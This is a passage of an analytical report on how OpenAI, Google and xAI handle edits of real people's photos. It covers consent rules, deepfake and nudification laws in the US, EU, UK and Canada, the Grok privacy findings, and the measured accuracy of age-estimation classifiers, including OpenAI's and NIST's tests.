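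| Public figures | No separate rule in the current terms; opt-out form since 2025 | Help page's consent wording makes no exception for them | No separate rule |
| Children | No sexualisation and no shaming of their appearance; ordinary edits unclear | No content relating to child sexual abuse or exploitation | No sexualisation or exploitation |

The ex-partner's bench picture would break a rule at each company. OpenAI and Google require the woman's consent, and at xAI the picture would probably count as placing her in a false light. The companies may differ more on this case in practice than they appear to in the table, because the violation depends on facts about her that are not in the photo.

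She can also complain if she finds out about the picture. Google accepts complaints from people whose likeness another user has generated or altered in its Gemini app without their explicit consent. Complainants must be at least 18, have a personal Google account and live in a region where Google offers selfie verification, so a fifteen-year-old whose classmate has altered her photo can't use this procedure herself. Under *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026), xAI lets people report images without an account and promises to remove them within 48 hours, but the procedure covers only intimate images. The bench picture would not qualify because it contains no nudity.

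Other companies' rules often cover a particular use of a picture. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* (2026) bars people who sell AI images through its stock library from referring to real, known people in their prompts. That protects buyers and celebrities in a commercial market but has little to do with someone retouching a family photo at home. Midjourney, an image-generation company, tells users not to make images for political campaigns or to influence an election, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a page on a site that tracks such terms. A ban on campaign images covers a flattering portrait of a candidate as well as a fake image of an arrest, but it doesn't cover an image that fakes someone's endorsement of a diet pill.

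Meta's Muse Image feature drew on adults' public Instagram accounts unless they opted out, but Meta later abandoned it. At its 2026 developer conference, Apple demonstrated how users could turn any photo of a person into a new photorealistic image by describing the changes. In *Generating Images of Real People Without Their Consent*, a post on Apple's developer forum, jouzas called this creepy and suggested that Apple should at least display a warning. A warning would be a weak safeguard, but users would see it while editing, when few people are reading terms of service.

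### How OpenAI changed its mind

OpenAI has both tightened and loosened its rules on depicting real people since DALL·E 3. When it launched Sora in December 2024, it restricted uploads of people. The GPT-4o image generator, released in ChatGPT three months later, accepted photos of adults for editing and could draw adult public figures from a text prompt.

In the addendum, OpenAI justified the change by citing educational, historical, satirical and political uses. It gave public figures the same safeguards as any adult in an uploaded photo, including limits on erotic, violent and hateful images, and let them opt out of being depicted. It still tried to block photorealistic images of underage public figures.

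Politicians did not need to do anything to stay out of generated pictures under the DALL·E rule, but the new rule required them to opt out by filling in a form. OpenAI offered the form for pictures generated from text prompts, where a filter can look for the politician's name. Such a filter is little help when someone uploads a photo instead.

In the same document, OpenAI announced that the generator would refuse to imitate the style of a living artist. OpenAI called this a conservative choice and said it was responding to concerns in the creative community. Artists therefore got by default the kind of protection for their style that politicians had to request for their faces. It is hard to argue that copying someone's style harms them more than using their face, so the difference is probably due partly to who had complained.

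In October 2025, the actor Bryan Cranston objected that Sora users had made deepfakes of him without consent or payment. OpenAI then issued a joint statement with him, SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies about protecting voices and likenesses. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reported that users would no longer be able to make videos with celebrities' likenesses or voices. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, by March 2026 the company was taking measures to block depictions of public figures, except those who had joined through Sora's "characters" feature, which lets people set up their own likeness and decide who may use it.

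OpenAI had chosen opposite defaults for two of its products. A senator who did nothing could appear in a ChatGPT image but was supposed to be blocked in a Sora video. There are good reasons to treat video more strictly, since a clip with a convincing voice may deceive more people than a still, and Sora had a public feed through which clips could spread. But these are differences of degree, and a photorealistic still of an arrest can mislead voters too. OpenAI stopped offering Sora on 26 April 2026, which ended the inconsistency without settling which default was better.

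OpenAI never settled on one rule across its products for uploaded photos of private adults. ChatGPT accepted them from March 2025. Sora 2 restricted uploads showing photorealistic people when it launched later that year, and Sora then accepted them if users attested that the people shown had consented.

### Photos of children

In March 2025, OpenAI did not allow users to edit uploaded images of photorealistic children "at launch", and said it would consider later whether it could allow this safely. Users could still ask for a photorealistic child in a new image, subject to the other content rules. The restriction therefore protected real children whose photos someone had.

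To block edits to photorealistic images of children, OpenAI built a classifier that sorted each upload into one of three groups: no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult or a photorealistic child. If a photo contained both an adult and a child, the classifier was supposed to return "child", and OpenAI tuned it to do the same in doubtful cases. Users therefore couldn't edit a photo of a grandfather holding a baby, even to remove a stranger behind them. Some young-looking adults also couldn't edit their own portraits.

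Jang said the company was playing it safe with minors, a deliberate exception to the more permissive rules she was defending. The argument for the exception is strong, because a child's agreement doesn't count and a filter that allows harmless edits will also allow some harmful ones that look harmless. The exception inconveniences parents, who take many photos of their children and have ordinary reasons to brighten them.

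OpenAI's current documents do not make clear whether the 2025 restriction still applies. OpenAI's November 2026 usage policies ban child sexual abuse material, the sexualisation of anyone under 18, and shaming minors for their body type or appearance. A user may not, for instance, make a classmate look fat to mock him. The policies contain no rule about innocent edits, such as replacing a grey sky in a photo of a child's birthday party. The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, dated 8 September 2026, mentions several sets of tests for higher-risk categories involving minors, but does not repeat or withdraw the restriction.

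OpenAI's user instructions, *Images in ChatGPT*, also contain no special rule for photos of children. They explain how to upload a photo and describe the desired changes. Teenagers who use ChatGPT may get a reminder not to share sensitive personal information before they upload an image, and a parent may be able to switch off image editing on a linked account. These measures depend on the account holder's age, so they don't apply when an adult uploads a photo of a child.

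By March 2026, Sora applied stricter moderation to images with children or young-looking people, dig.watch reported, which implies that it accepted some of them. This suggests that OpenAI had moved away from a complete ban, at least for video. It doesn't show that ChatGPT accepted such images, since the two products also had different rules for adults. The service terms require express consent for "any person" but don't specify who gives it for a toddler. Most people would say the parents, but a generator lacks information about whether the user is one.

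All three companies in the table clearly forbid sexualised images of children. But a parent could not tell from OpenAI's service terms, usage policies and help page whether its image generator would accept the birthday photo.

### Consent on paper and in the product

OpenAI's most direct statement that it requires consent is in its guidance for people who make images, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025). An unofficial copy dated July 2025 tells users not to edit images of any real individual "without their explicit consent". It makes no exception for harmless edits or famous people. The current service terms concern reproducing a likeness rather than editing an image, but nearly every edit that keeps a face does both.

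The product requires much less. Neither OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5 nor its help page describes a step at which anyone asks whether the person in the photo agreed. OpenAI's *Creating images with ChatGPT* (2026), a short guide to writing prompts, recommends uploading a reference photo when making pictures of real people, because the result will be more accurate, and tells users to make sure they have permission.

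The layers lead to different results in the case of the colleague on the beach. The service terms require her express consent. The Model Spec, if it applies to photos as it does to documents, has the model assume that the user is allowed to supply the picture. The filters check for sexual content, violence, deception and other violations, and might find none. ChatGPT would then make the image, and the consent rule would matter only if she later saw it and complained.

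A rule that software can't enforce may still be worth having. Users can learn from it what the company expects, and the company can act on a complaint without first proving that the picture was harassing or defamatory. But OpenAI's service terms are so broad that someone who adds a party hat to a friend's photo has probably broken them, so they are a poor guide to which edits OpenAI objects to. The usage policies are narrower, and users can at least learn from them that the problem is realistic pictures that mislead. OpenAI would help users more by saying which of the two it intends to enforce.

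Google's position is similar, though it claims to do more. It looks for uses of people's images without their consent, but most of the evidence presumably has to come from complaints, which people can make only after they discover the picture.

OpenAI announced its restriction on children's photos in a system card and enforced it with a classifier, but the usage policies now in force contain no matching prohibition. If such a filter refused a father's request, he could not learn why from those policies. If he assumed that he had broken a rule, he might reasonably wonder whether OpenAI suspected him of wrongdoing.

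xAI's technical filter and written policy overlap but don't match. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the company said it had introduced technical measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. The August policy forbids an "intimate or sexual context", which may or may not include a woman in a bikini at a swimming pool. The technical block is easier to apply than this rule because clothing is visible in the output. The policy's ban on a false light is harder to automate. A picture of a man shaking hands with a convicted fraudster is false if they never met, but a filter that examines only the picture can't determine whether they did.

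## What the law requires of generators

A company can change its own rules on photos of people whenever it likes, and the people pictured have no say. The law gives them claims that don't depend on company policy. Depending on the country and the picture, these claims may be against the user who asked for the edit, the company that runs the generator or the platform where the result is posted. Legislators regulated users and platforms first, because intimate photos spread online long before software could generate them. They have only recently begun to regulate generators.

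### Users and platforms

American states began passing laws against "revenge porn" in the early 2010s, and by 2023 all but two had some law on intimate image abuse, according to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026). The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act became law on 19 May 2025. It prohibits publishing intimate images, real or AI-generated, of identifiable people without their consent. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid complaint.

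The Act does not prohibit a generator from making the picture. A man who uses one to turn a photo of his former partner into a nude image, and keeps the result to himself, hasn't published anything. An editing service that returns the file only to him is probably not a platform under the Act, since the term covers sites where users post content for others.

In England and Wales, he would already have committed a crime under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act created an offence, in force since February 2026, of making or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent. The offence reflects the view that making such an image wrongs the person in it even if nobody else sees it. It targets the person who wants the image, so in December 2025 the British government announced that it would also criminalise creating and supplying nudification tools, which are programs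 built to undress people in photos.

The picture of an ex-partner drunk on a park bench falls outside all these offences because she is dressed. Two proposals go further. In 2025 the Danish government proposed a copyright amendment that would let people object when others publicly share realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice without consent. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death. In the United States, the version of the NO FAKES bill reintroduced in April 2025 would give everyone a right to control highly realistic digital replicas of their voice and likeness. Both proposals generally require consent but make exceptions for satire and parody, so the prime minister could not use them to suppress a picture of himself on a giant snail.

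Neither proposal would change much about how a general image editor behaves. The Danish rule concerns sharing. The NO FAKES bill would make companies liable for products designed primarily to produce unauthorised replicas of particular people, which doesn't describe ChatGPT. The ex-partner would have a claim against the man who posted the bench picture, but the service that generated it would probably have done nothing unlawful.

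### The European ban on nudification

The EU has gone furthest in regulating the generator itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, to ban nudification. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the main provisions. They prohibit AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent to that particular use. A parallel provision covers child sexual abuse material, for which a consent exception would make no sense.

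A provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, can break the ban in two ways. The first is to intend the system for this purpose, as the maker of a nudification app does. The second matters more for general-purpose generators such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. These are prohibited if they lack reasonable and adequate safeguards and such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. The safeguards must reliably prevent the images, account for foreseeable misuse and correct misuse that people observe or report.

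For a general image editor, then, the ban works as a safety standard. The company may sell a model capable of drawing a nude of a real person if its safeguards are good enough. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. The quoted provisions don't set a minimum detection rate, and it is hard to say what "reliably" should mean for a service that handles many requests. If a service receives a million requests to edit photos of people and 1% are for sexualised images, a filter that catches 90% of those still lets a thousand through. The Commission may clarify the standard in its guidelines. It is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

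Providers can't easily rely on the consent exception, because a user's attestation doesn't prove that the person depicted agreed. A cautious company will therefore block these images for everyone, including adults who want images of themselves.

The ban is also narrow. It doesn't cover a picture of a colleague in a bikini that shows no intimate parts, even if she is appalled by it. An edit to an existing nude doesn't count as manipulation if it exposes nothing more and leaves any sexual activity unchanged, so a photographer can still correct the lighting.

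Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. A dedicated nudification app may be a small business, and one with a turnover of €2 million would face a fine of at most €140,000. Enforcement also depends on national authorities. In the week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026).

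Individuals who make these images at home fall mostly under national criminal law. The AI Act's duties on "deployers", those who use an AI system, do not cover personal, non-professional use. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making manipulated sexual images of people and then sharing them publicly without consent.

The AI Act also requires providers to mark AI-generated or manipulated images in a machine-readable format. The grace period for systems already on the market before August ended on 2 December. Jarovsky notes an exception for standard editing and for changes that don't substantially alter the original. Providers probably have to mark an image that puts a colleague on a beach, but not a wedding photo that has only been brightened. The mark can help show that the colleague was never there, but not whether she agreed to the edit.

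### Privacy authorities and the Grok cases

Privacy law applies to more than intimate images, because it protects information about people whether or not a picture is intimate. Sixty-one data protection authorities issued the *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026) on 23 February 2026, in response to systems that produce realistic images of identifiable people "without their knowledge and consent". They named defamatory depictions and cyberbullying as well as intimate images. The UK regulator, the ICO, described the statement as the authorities' united position in *International Data Protection Authorities issue joint statement on privacy risks* (2026).

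The authorities expect companies to build robust safeguards against misuse, to be open about what their systems can do and what happens to people who misuse them, and to remove harmful content quickly on request. They also want stronger protection for children, with information that children and parents can understand. In the statement, the authorities remind companies of laws that already apply, without adding new legal duties, and say they intend to share information about enforcement. No US authority signed it, although OpenAI, Google and xAI are American companies.

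Canada's privacy commissioner has since explained in detail how an older privacy law applies to an image editor. He opened complaints against xAI and X Corp., which runs the social network X, on 15 January 2026, after users had made sexualised images of real people with Grok on a very large scale. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published the findings on 11 June in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). The commissioner found that both companies had broken PIPEDA, the federal privacy law for businesses, by using people's personal information without valid consent and for a purpose that a reasonable person would consider inappropriate.

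The commissioner first had to decide whether a fake image is personal information, since the scene in it never happened. He held that it is, because it appears to be about a specific individual, even if what it conveys is false. Anyone applying contextual integrity to edited photos faces the same question, and the commissioner's reasoning about consent is also close to that theory. He wrote that people who post a holiday photo for friends and family would not expect a stranger to turn it into a sexualised image. He concluded that the companies needed express consent because of this expectation, the sensitivity of such images and the risk of serious harm.

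The commissioner held the companies accountable for the content their users generate. The companies had argued that users "bear primary responsibility" because the user writes the prompt and therefore collects and uses the information, for personal or artistic purposes that the law exempts. This argument has some merit, since the user chooses the victim and the request. But the commissioner pointed out that the companies built the tool, host it, collect the photos and prompts, and do all this commercially. If he had accepted their argument, nobody able to install a filter would have had a legal reason to do so.

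The companies had no process for checking consent. The commissioner conceded that one might be difficult or even impractical on a general social network or a freely available chatbot, but he did not accept this as an excuse, because the companies had chosen to build their products that way. He concluded that where a company can't verify consent, it must have safeguards that effectively prevent the images. This duty, which he based on privacy law, is much the same as the one in the EU's AI Act.

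Much of the commissioner's criticism concerned how xAI had assessed the risks beforehand. In its privacy assessment, xAI considered that someone might use Grok for sexual exploitation, but rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a low risk given its existing safeguards. It did not consider that large numbers of people might do this at once. Nor did it assess the @Grok account separately, reasoning that the account only gave access to existing functions. The commissioner disagreed because @Grok posts its pictures in public threads, while the standalone app shows them only to the user unless that user shares a link.

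The companies started their crisis procedure on 28 December 2025 but took more than ten days to introduce the main technical measures, which the commissioner considered too slow. X Corp. later reported that violations had fallen by about half, but the commissioner found this unpersuasive because the company didn't disclose the original number.

Canada's Privacy Commissioner recommended that the companies behind Grok suspend its image generator until they could show that their safeguards worked, and that they have independent auditors test those safeguards every year. The companies disputed his conclusions and declined to suspend the generator, but agreed to the audits and most of his other recommendations. The case was unresolved when he published his findings. He could not fine the companies or order them to comply, and his office used the case to call for a law that would let him do both.

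His investigation covered only sexualised images. The reasoning that a fake is personal information would apply equally to the bench picture or a party hat, but the form of consent the law requires depends on how sensitive the information is and what people would expect, so implied consent might be enough for the hat. Regulators have yet to decide what form of consent is needed for ordinary edits, which make up most requests.

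Elsewhere, the cases against Grok's owners are at an earlier stage. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X in early 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, 2026). In the United States, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon have sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, under state consumer protection laws (Chen, *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*, 2026). Virginia filed its case on 23 November.

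Both states allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards, according to Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026). A company can avoid that kind of claim by promising less. Oregon also alleges that the weak safeguards themselves breach its trade law, a reading that would impose something like a duty of care on the maker. Neither court had ruled by early December.

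xAI has meanwhile tried to put its own view of responsibility into practice by suing a user over prohibited deepfakes. It is asking for compensation and a lifetime ban from the service, according to Sostav.ru's *xAI подала в суд на пользователя за создание запрещенных дипфейков* (2026).

### Recognising faces in order to protect them

To keep a promise never to edit the colleague's picture, a company would have to run face recognition on every upload. Biometric privacy law makes this risky, mainly because the company would also be scanning everyone else's face.

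The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts biometric data used to identify a particular person in the same protected category as data on health or religion. Companies may process such data only if an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. An ordinary photo enters this category only when software processes the face in a way that allows unique identification, for example by matching embeddings against a gallery. Detecting a face or estimating whether it looks under eighteen usually does not put a photo in this category, though the rest of the GDPR still applies.

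The colleague can consent to having her own face stored, but the strangers in other people's uploads have not consented. The GDPR's exception for substantial public interest needs a basis in EU or national law, so a legislature could permit a protective register more easily than a company could justify one by itself.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), passed in 2008, requires a company to inform a person in writing and obtain a written release before collecting a scan of their face geometry. The Act exempts photographs, but courts have let people sue over face templates that software computed from photographs. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, and claimants need not prove any other harm. Since a 2024 amendment, a person can no longer collect damages again for each repeated scan. Even so, a company that negligently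 scanned a million people in Illinois could owe a billion dollars. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a BIPA case about software that suggested names for the faces in users' photos.

Good intentions are not a defence under either law. This is frustrating in the colleague's case, but a general exception for protective scanning would be easy to abuse, since a company could build a database of everyone's faces and call it a safeguard. Checks on a user's own face, such as the selfie verification in Google's complaint procedure, are easier to justify because the user is present and can agree.

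These limits push companies towards rules that don't depend on identity. A service can block every realistic nude of a real person without knowing who anyone is. It can't block every image like the bench picture, because the woman might have asked for the same scene as a joke, and the law makes it difficult to find out whether she is someone who has objected.

### Whether the law changes behaviour

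Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested whether the TAKE IT DOWN Act reduced the sharing of sexual deepfakes. They counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and on two sexual image forums they call Website A and Website B. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025, and a major deepfake site closed a week later after losing a service provider. The researchers could not separate the effects of two events so close together, so they treated them as one shock.

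To estimate what would have happened otherwise, they used a synthetic control. This is a weighted average of other pornographic categories on the same site, chosen to follow the deepfake category as closely as possible before the shock:

forecast(t) = w₁·Y₁(t) + w₂·Y₂(t) + …, with no negative weights and all weights adding up to 1.

Here Y₁(t) is the number of posts in the first comparison category in week t. The estimated effect is the gap between the real count and the forecast after the shock. The researchers then repeated the calculation for each comparison category, as if the law had targeted it, to see how unusual the real gap was.

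| Category | Average weekly gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan adult requests, posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |
| Website A deepfakes, posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A deepfakes, newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B "AI-generated", posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B "AI-generated", newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Website B "Fakes", posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B "Celebrities", posts | −65 | 0.167 |

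Activity rose clearly in most categories and did not clearly fall in any. (The p-value for 4chan is the lowest possible with only ten categories to rank.) In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on the 4chan board, 86.1% contained requests for sexual deepfakes, mostly of private people such as girlfriends, wives, colleagues and classmates.

Some of the rise probably came from users of the closed site moving elsewhere. But this could hardly account for all of it, even if the site was much busier towards the end, because the site had only 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week.

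The study is good evidence that the Act did not cause a visible drop, but weaker evidence that it caused the increase. On Website A, posts began to diverge from the forecast in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote and around the time of a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. Image generators were also improving quickly in 2025, which would raise activity in deepfake categories more than in others. The forecast can't correct for that. More importantly, the data end in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to start removing images. The researchers measured how people reacted to a new criminal offense and to the closure of one site, and found no sign that the forums were removing anything.

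An earlier experiment suggests that removal duties can work when platforms risk liability for ignoring them. In 2024, Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X and reported half as non-consensual nudity and half as copyright infringement. X removed all the images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others in more than three weeks. Fontana and colleagues cite this failure as a reason to want better reporting systems. American copyright law shields platforms from liability for users' uploads only if they act promptly on complaints, and there was no comparable federal rule for intimate images at the time. The experiment was small and covered only one platform, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

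The TAKE IT DOWN Act now also sets a deadline for removing intimate images, so repeating Qiwei and colleagues' experiment would be a fairly direct test of the removal duty. There is less evidence about how the law affects generators. xAI introduced its main restrictions on Grok on 8 and 14 January 2026, just before the Canadian complaints, so public anger and the prospect of regulation may have mattered more than any formal decision. Fontana and colleagues found that Grok was still producing sexualised images of real people in February and March. The EU's ban is the first of these laws to allow large fines for weak safeguards in a general-purpose generator, but it is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

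## Tests of age estimation from faces

Stricter legal or company rules for photos of children protect a child only if the generator detects that the photo shows a child. Age estimates from faces are often off by a few years, which hardly matters for a toddler or a pensioner but matters a lot for anyone between about 14 and 25.

### From a face to a number or a label

Most age estimation software serves websites that have to keep minors out. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) describes the software's four stages. A detector locates the face. A liveness check then tests whether a living person is in front of the camera, rather than a printed photo or a replayed video. Next, a neural network trained on faces of known age estimates the person's age in years. Finally, the software compares that estimate with a threshold.

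An image generator can't use the liveness check, because that check is designed to reject photos. The person may be in profile, partly hidden or wearing heavy make-up. The photo may also be old. For example, a forty-year-old woman who wants to restore her school portrait uploads a picture of a child, although she is now an adult and clearly consents.

A developer can also train a network to sort faces directly into "child" and "adult", without estimating an age first. OpenAI's classifiers return labels of this kind. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public test of these programs, found that software built only to decide whether someone is over or under 18 did so no better than software that estimates any age. The evidence is thin, though, because five of the six developers in the first published round had built their yes-or-no function on top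 of their age estimator, as Rijo notes.

Estimating age in years has a practical advantage, because anyone can understand a rule that treats people who look under 25 as children. A classifier's threshold is a score that doesn't translate into years, so when OpenAI says it labels borderline cases "child", outsiders can't tell whether the border is nearer 19 or 25.

### Why the cut-off sits above 18

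Suppose an estimator is right on average and its errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 4 years. For a person of true age a and a cut-off of T, the chance of an estimate at or above the cut-off is

P(treated as an adult) = 1 − Φ((T − a) / 4),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The mean absolute error, which is the average gap between estimated and true age in either direction, would be about 3.2 years. That is fairly typical of the commercial software NIST has tested on young adults.

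| True age | Treated as an adult, cut-off 18 | Cut-off 21 | Cut-off 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 17 | 40% | 16% | 2% |
| 22 | 84% | 60% | 23% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 99% | 89% |

With a cut-off at an estimated age of 18, about 40% of 17-year-olds pass as adults. Raising the cut-off to 25 reduces that to about 2%, but also blocks about 77% of 22-year-olds. No cut-off works well for both groups, because they are only five years apart and estimates for people of the same age vary by more than that.

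Websites usually accept this trade-off. Rijo reports that a cut-off of 25 has become standard for a legal limit of 18, and that visitors who look younger have to prove their age another way, such as with a document or a credit card. He cites one vendor's results, in which raising the cut-off from 25 to 31 reduced the share of underage people who passed from 2.9% to 0.3% but increased the share of adults who faced an unnecessary extra check from 8.2% to 19.9%.

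A cut-off age that suits an online wine shop may be too high for an image generator that blocks every edit of a child. If a 22-year-old customer's estimated age falls below the shop's cut-off, she can take an extra minute to show her passport. A generator with the same cut-off would refuse to edit a photo of her uploaded by a colleague, because she isn't there to prove her age and may not know about the upload.

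The harm from mistaking an adult for a child depends on what the service does with the label. If "child" only tightens the limits on sexual and violent content, a 22-year-old whom the software takes for a minor loses very little, since she can still make edits such as brightening the sky behind her. In Sora, OpenAI rejected requests to animate an uploaded image of someone under 18, but for text prompts about minors it applied much stricter thresholds for sexual, violent and self-harm content. Tightening limits instead of refusing outright lets a service set a high age cut-off for the content that would most harm a missed child, without blocking adults' ordinary edits. A rule against undressing anyone in a photo needs no age estimate.

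### OpenAI's test of the Sora classifier

When OpenAI launched Sora in December 2024, it published test results for its under-18 classifier. The test set contained 4,974 images in four groups. The classifier was supposed to flag only one group, realistic children, because Sora's rules allowed non-sexual cartoons and sketches of children.

| Images | Number | Flagged as a child | Accuracy from the counts | Accuracy as printed |
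|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic children | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.86% | 97.86% |
| Realistic adults | 1,370 | 36 | 97.37% | 99.28% |
| Fictitious adults | 965 | 7 | 99.27% | 97.37% |
| Fictitious children | 1,050 | 323 | 69.24% | 69.24% |

OpenAI appears to have swapped the printed accuracies of two categories, realistic adults and fictitious adults. The printed figure implies that the classifier would refuse about 7 in 1,000 photos of real adults, but the counts imply about 26.

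The classifier missed 34 realistic children, for a recall of 97.86%. Its precision was lower, at 80.95%, mostly because it mistook drawings and other invented images of children for photos. These accounted for 323 of its 366 wrong flags, and in each it got the age right. Among realistic images alone, 1,555 of 1,591 flags were correct, a precision of nearly 98%.

These results are good, but they may not carry over to teenagers. In the worked example, a cut-off that caught 98% of 17-year-olds would also flag more than three quarters of 22-year-olds, whereas Sora's classifier flagged fewer than 3% of realistic adults. The classifier may be more accurate than the example assumes, but it is more likely that most of the faces were well away from 18, since almost any software can separate eight-year-olds from forty-year-olds. OpenAI gives no ages for either group, so the results reveal little about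 how well the classifier works on people close to 18, who are the hardest to classify.

### The classifier for ChatGPT's images

OpenAI adapted Sora's classifier for the GPT-4o image generator, released in March 2025. The adapted version used three labels and stopped users from editing photos of children. OpenAI tested it on nearly 4,000 images, including 1,113 of photorealistic children and 919 of photorealistic adults.

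| Category | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic person of any age | 0.905 | 0.99 |
| Photorealistic adult | 0.80 | 0.776 |
| Photorealistic child | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Recall for children is about as high as Sora's, but recall for adults is surprisingly low. Of the adults, 22.4%, or about 206 people, received some other label.

Children outnumbered adults in this test, which is unlikely to be true of the photos people upload. Suppose instead that one in ten uploaded people is a child and that each photo shows one person. Among 10,000 photos, the classifier would block 970 of the 1,000 children and up to 2,016 of the 9,000 adults, so adults could account for up to 68% of the blocks. That share would be at most 19% if half the people were children, and could reach 96% if only one in a hundred were.

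Two thirds is an upper bound because the classifier may have given some of the missed adults its third label, "no photorealistic person", which would not have triggered this block. OpenAI reports that the classifier recognised 99% of photorealistic people as people, so it overlooked only about 20 of the 2,033. Even if all 20 were adults, it still labelled roughly 186 adults "child", and adults would account for about 65% of the blocks.

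Some of this was deliberate caution by OpenAI. A single threshold makes it hard to judge whether the trade-off was a good one. If a slightly lower setting had spared half of those adults but missed two more children per thousand, many people would still prefer the cautious setting, but some would not. OpenAI could show what its caution achieved by publishing recall for both groups at several thresholds.

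Under the same one-in-ten assumption, only about 20% of the blocks in Sora's counts would fall on realistic adults. This difference doesn't show that the classifier got worse in three months, because OpenAI used different sets of images, and one set may have contained far more students and young-looking adults than the other. Sora's classifier also had only two labels, so every adult it didn't flag counted as correct, while the newer one could misclassify an adult in two ways.

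Even the precision figures, 81% for Sora and 80% in the later test, are similar only by coincidence, because the errors were of different kinds. Nearly all of Sora's wrong flags were on fictitious children. In the later test, a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.80 imply about 270 wrong "child" labels, of which some 190 to 200 were on real adults. A company deciding whether to buy such a classifier would want to know which kind of error it makes.

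### What NIST's evaluation adds

NIST's evaluation covers only specialised age estimators, none of them OpenAI's, but it is independent, very large and more informative about people near the age limit. NIST says it started the evaluation with six algorithms that developers volunteered after a call in September 2023. Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, describes the method as a black-box test on sequestered photos, meaning that NIST runs the software without examining how it works and developers don't see the photos.

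*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) tested age estimation algorithms on around eleven million photos from American government files: visa photos taken in Mexico, police mugshots, portraits from immigration offices, and webcam pictures from border crossings. The August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms, whose mean absolute error on the immigration portraits of people aged 18 to 24 ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years. Progress has been steady but slow. On a set of visa photos that NIST had also used in 2014, the lowest error fell from 4.3 years to 3.1 in a decade.

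Photo quality can matter as much as the choice of software. An algorithm from the British company Yoti had an average error of 2.4 years on mugshots and 4.3 years on border photos of people in the same age group. Another algorithm, inbut-000, had an average error of 2.8 years on mugshots and 10.5 years on visa photos. NIST explains that the border photos often have poor lighting and turned heads, and that some of the visa images are photographs of printed photographs. Family snapshots have these defects too, along with sunglasses, party hats and beauty filters, so errors are probably larger on uploaded photos than on immigration portraits.

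NIST also bought some of the self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina has taken in the same pose almost every day since 2000. Rijo reports that the estimates had a day-to-day standard deviation of more than two years even for the steadiest of the first six algorithms. All six also overestimated his age by about five years. One man is a tiny sample, but the variation suggests that a filter could accept one picture of a 19-year-old at a party and refuse another of the same person there.

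The most useful figures for image generators are the rates at which software passes minors as adults. NIST calls these errors false positives because its tests check whether someone is old enough, but they are misses for a filter that looks for children. Hanaoka and colleagues found that, with a cut-off age of 25, the best of the 33 algorithms passed 1.9% of 17-year-olds, the middle one 7.8% and the worst 52%. These figures are averages across both sexes and six regions of birth, with each group weighted equally.

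Younger teenagers are easier to identify as underage. The best algorithms passed only about one 14-year-old in a thousand. An algorithm from the American company ROC passed 2% of 14-year-olds, 10% of 17-year-olds and almost 30% of 20-year-olds. A higher cut-off helps, as in the worked example. With a cut-off of 28 instead of 25, the same algorithm passed 2.3% of 17-year-olds.

The worked example underestimates how often good software passes 17-year-olds. Regula's algorithm had the lowest error on immigration portraits, averaging 2.2 years. If its errors followed a bell curve, it would pass about 0.2% of 17-year-olds at a cut-off of 25, but it passed 2.4%, more than ten times as many. The comparison is rough, since the average error comes from people aged 18 to 24 and a different mix of regions, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Large overestimates are evidently more common than the average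 error suggests, at least for some groups.

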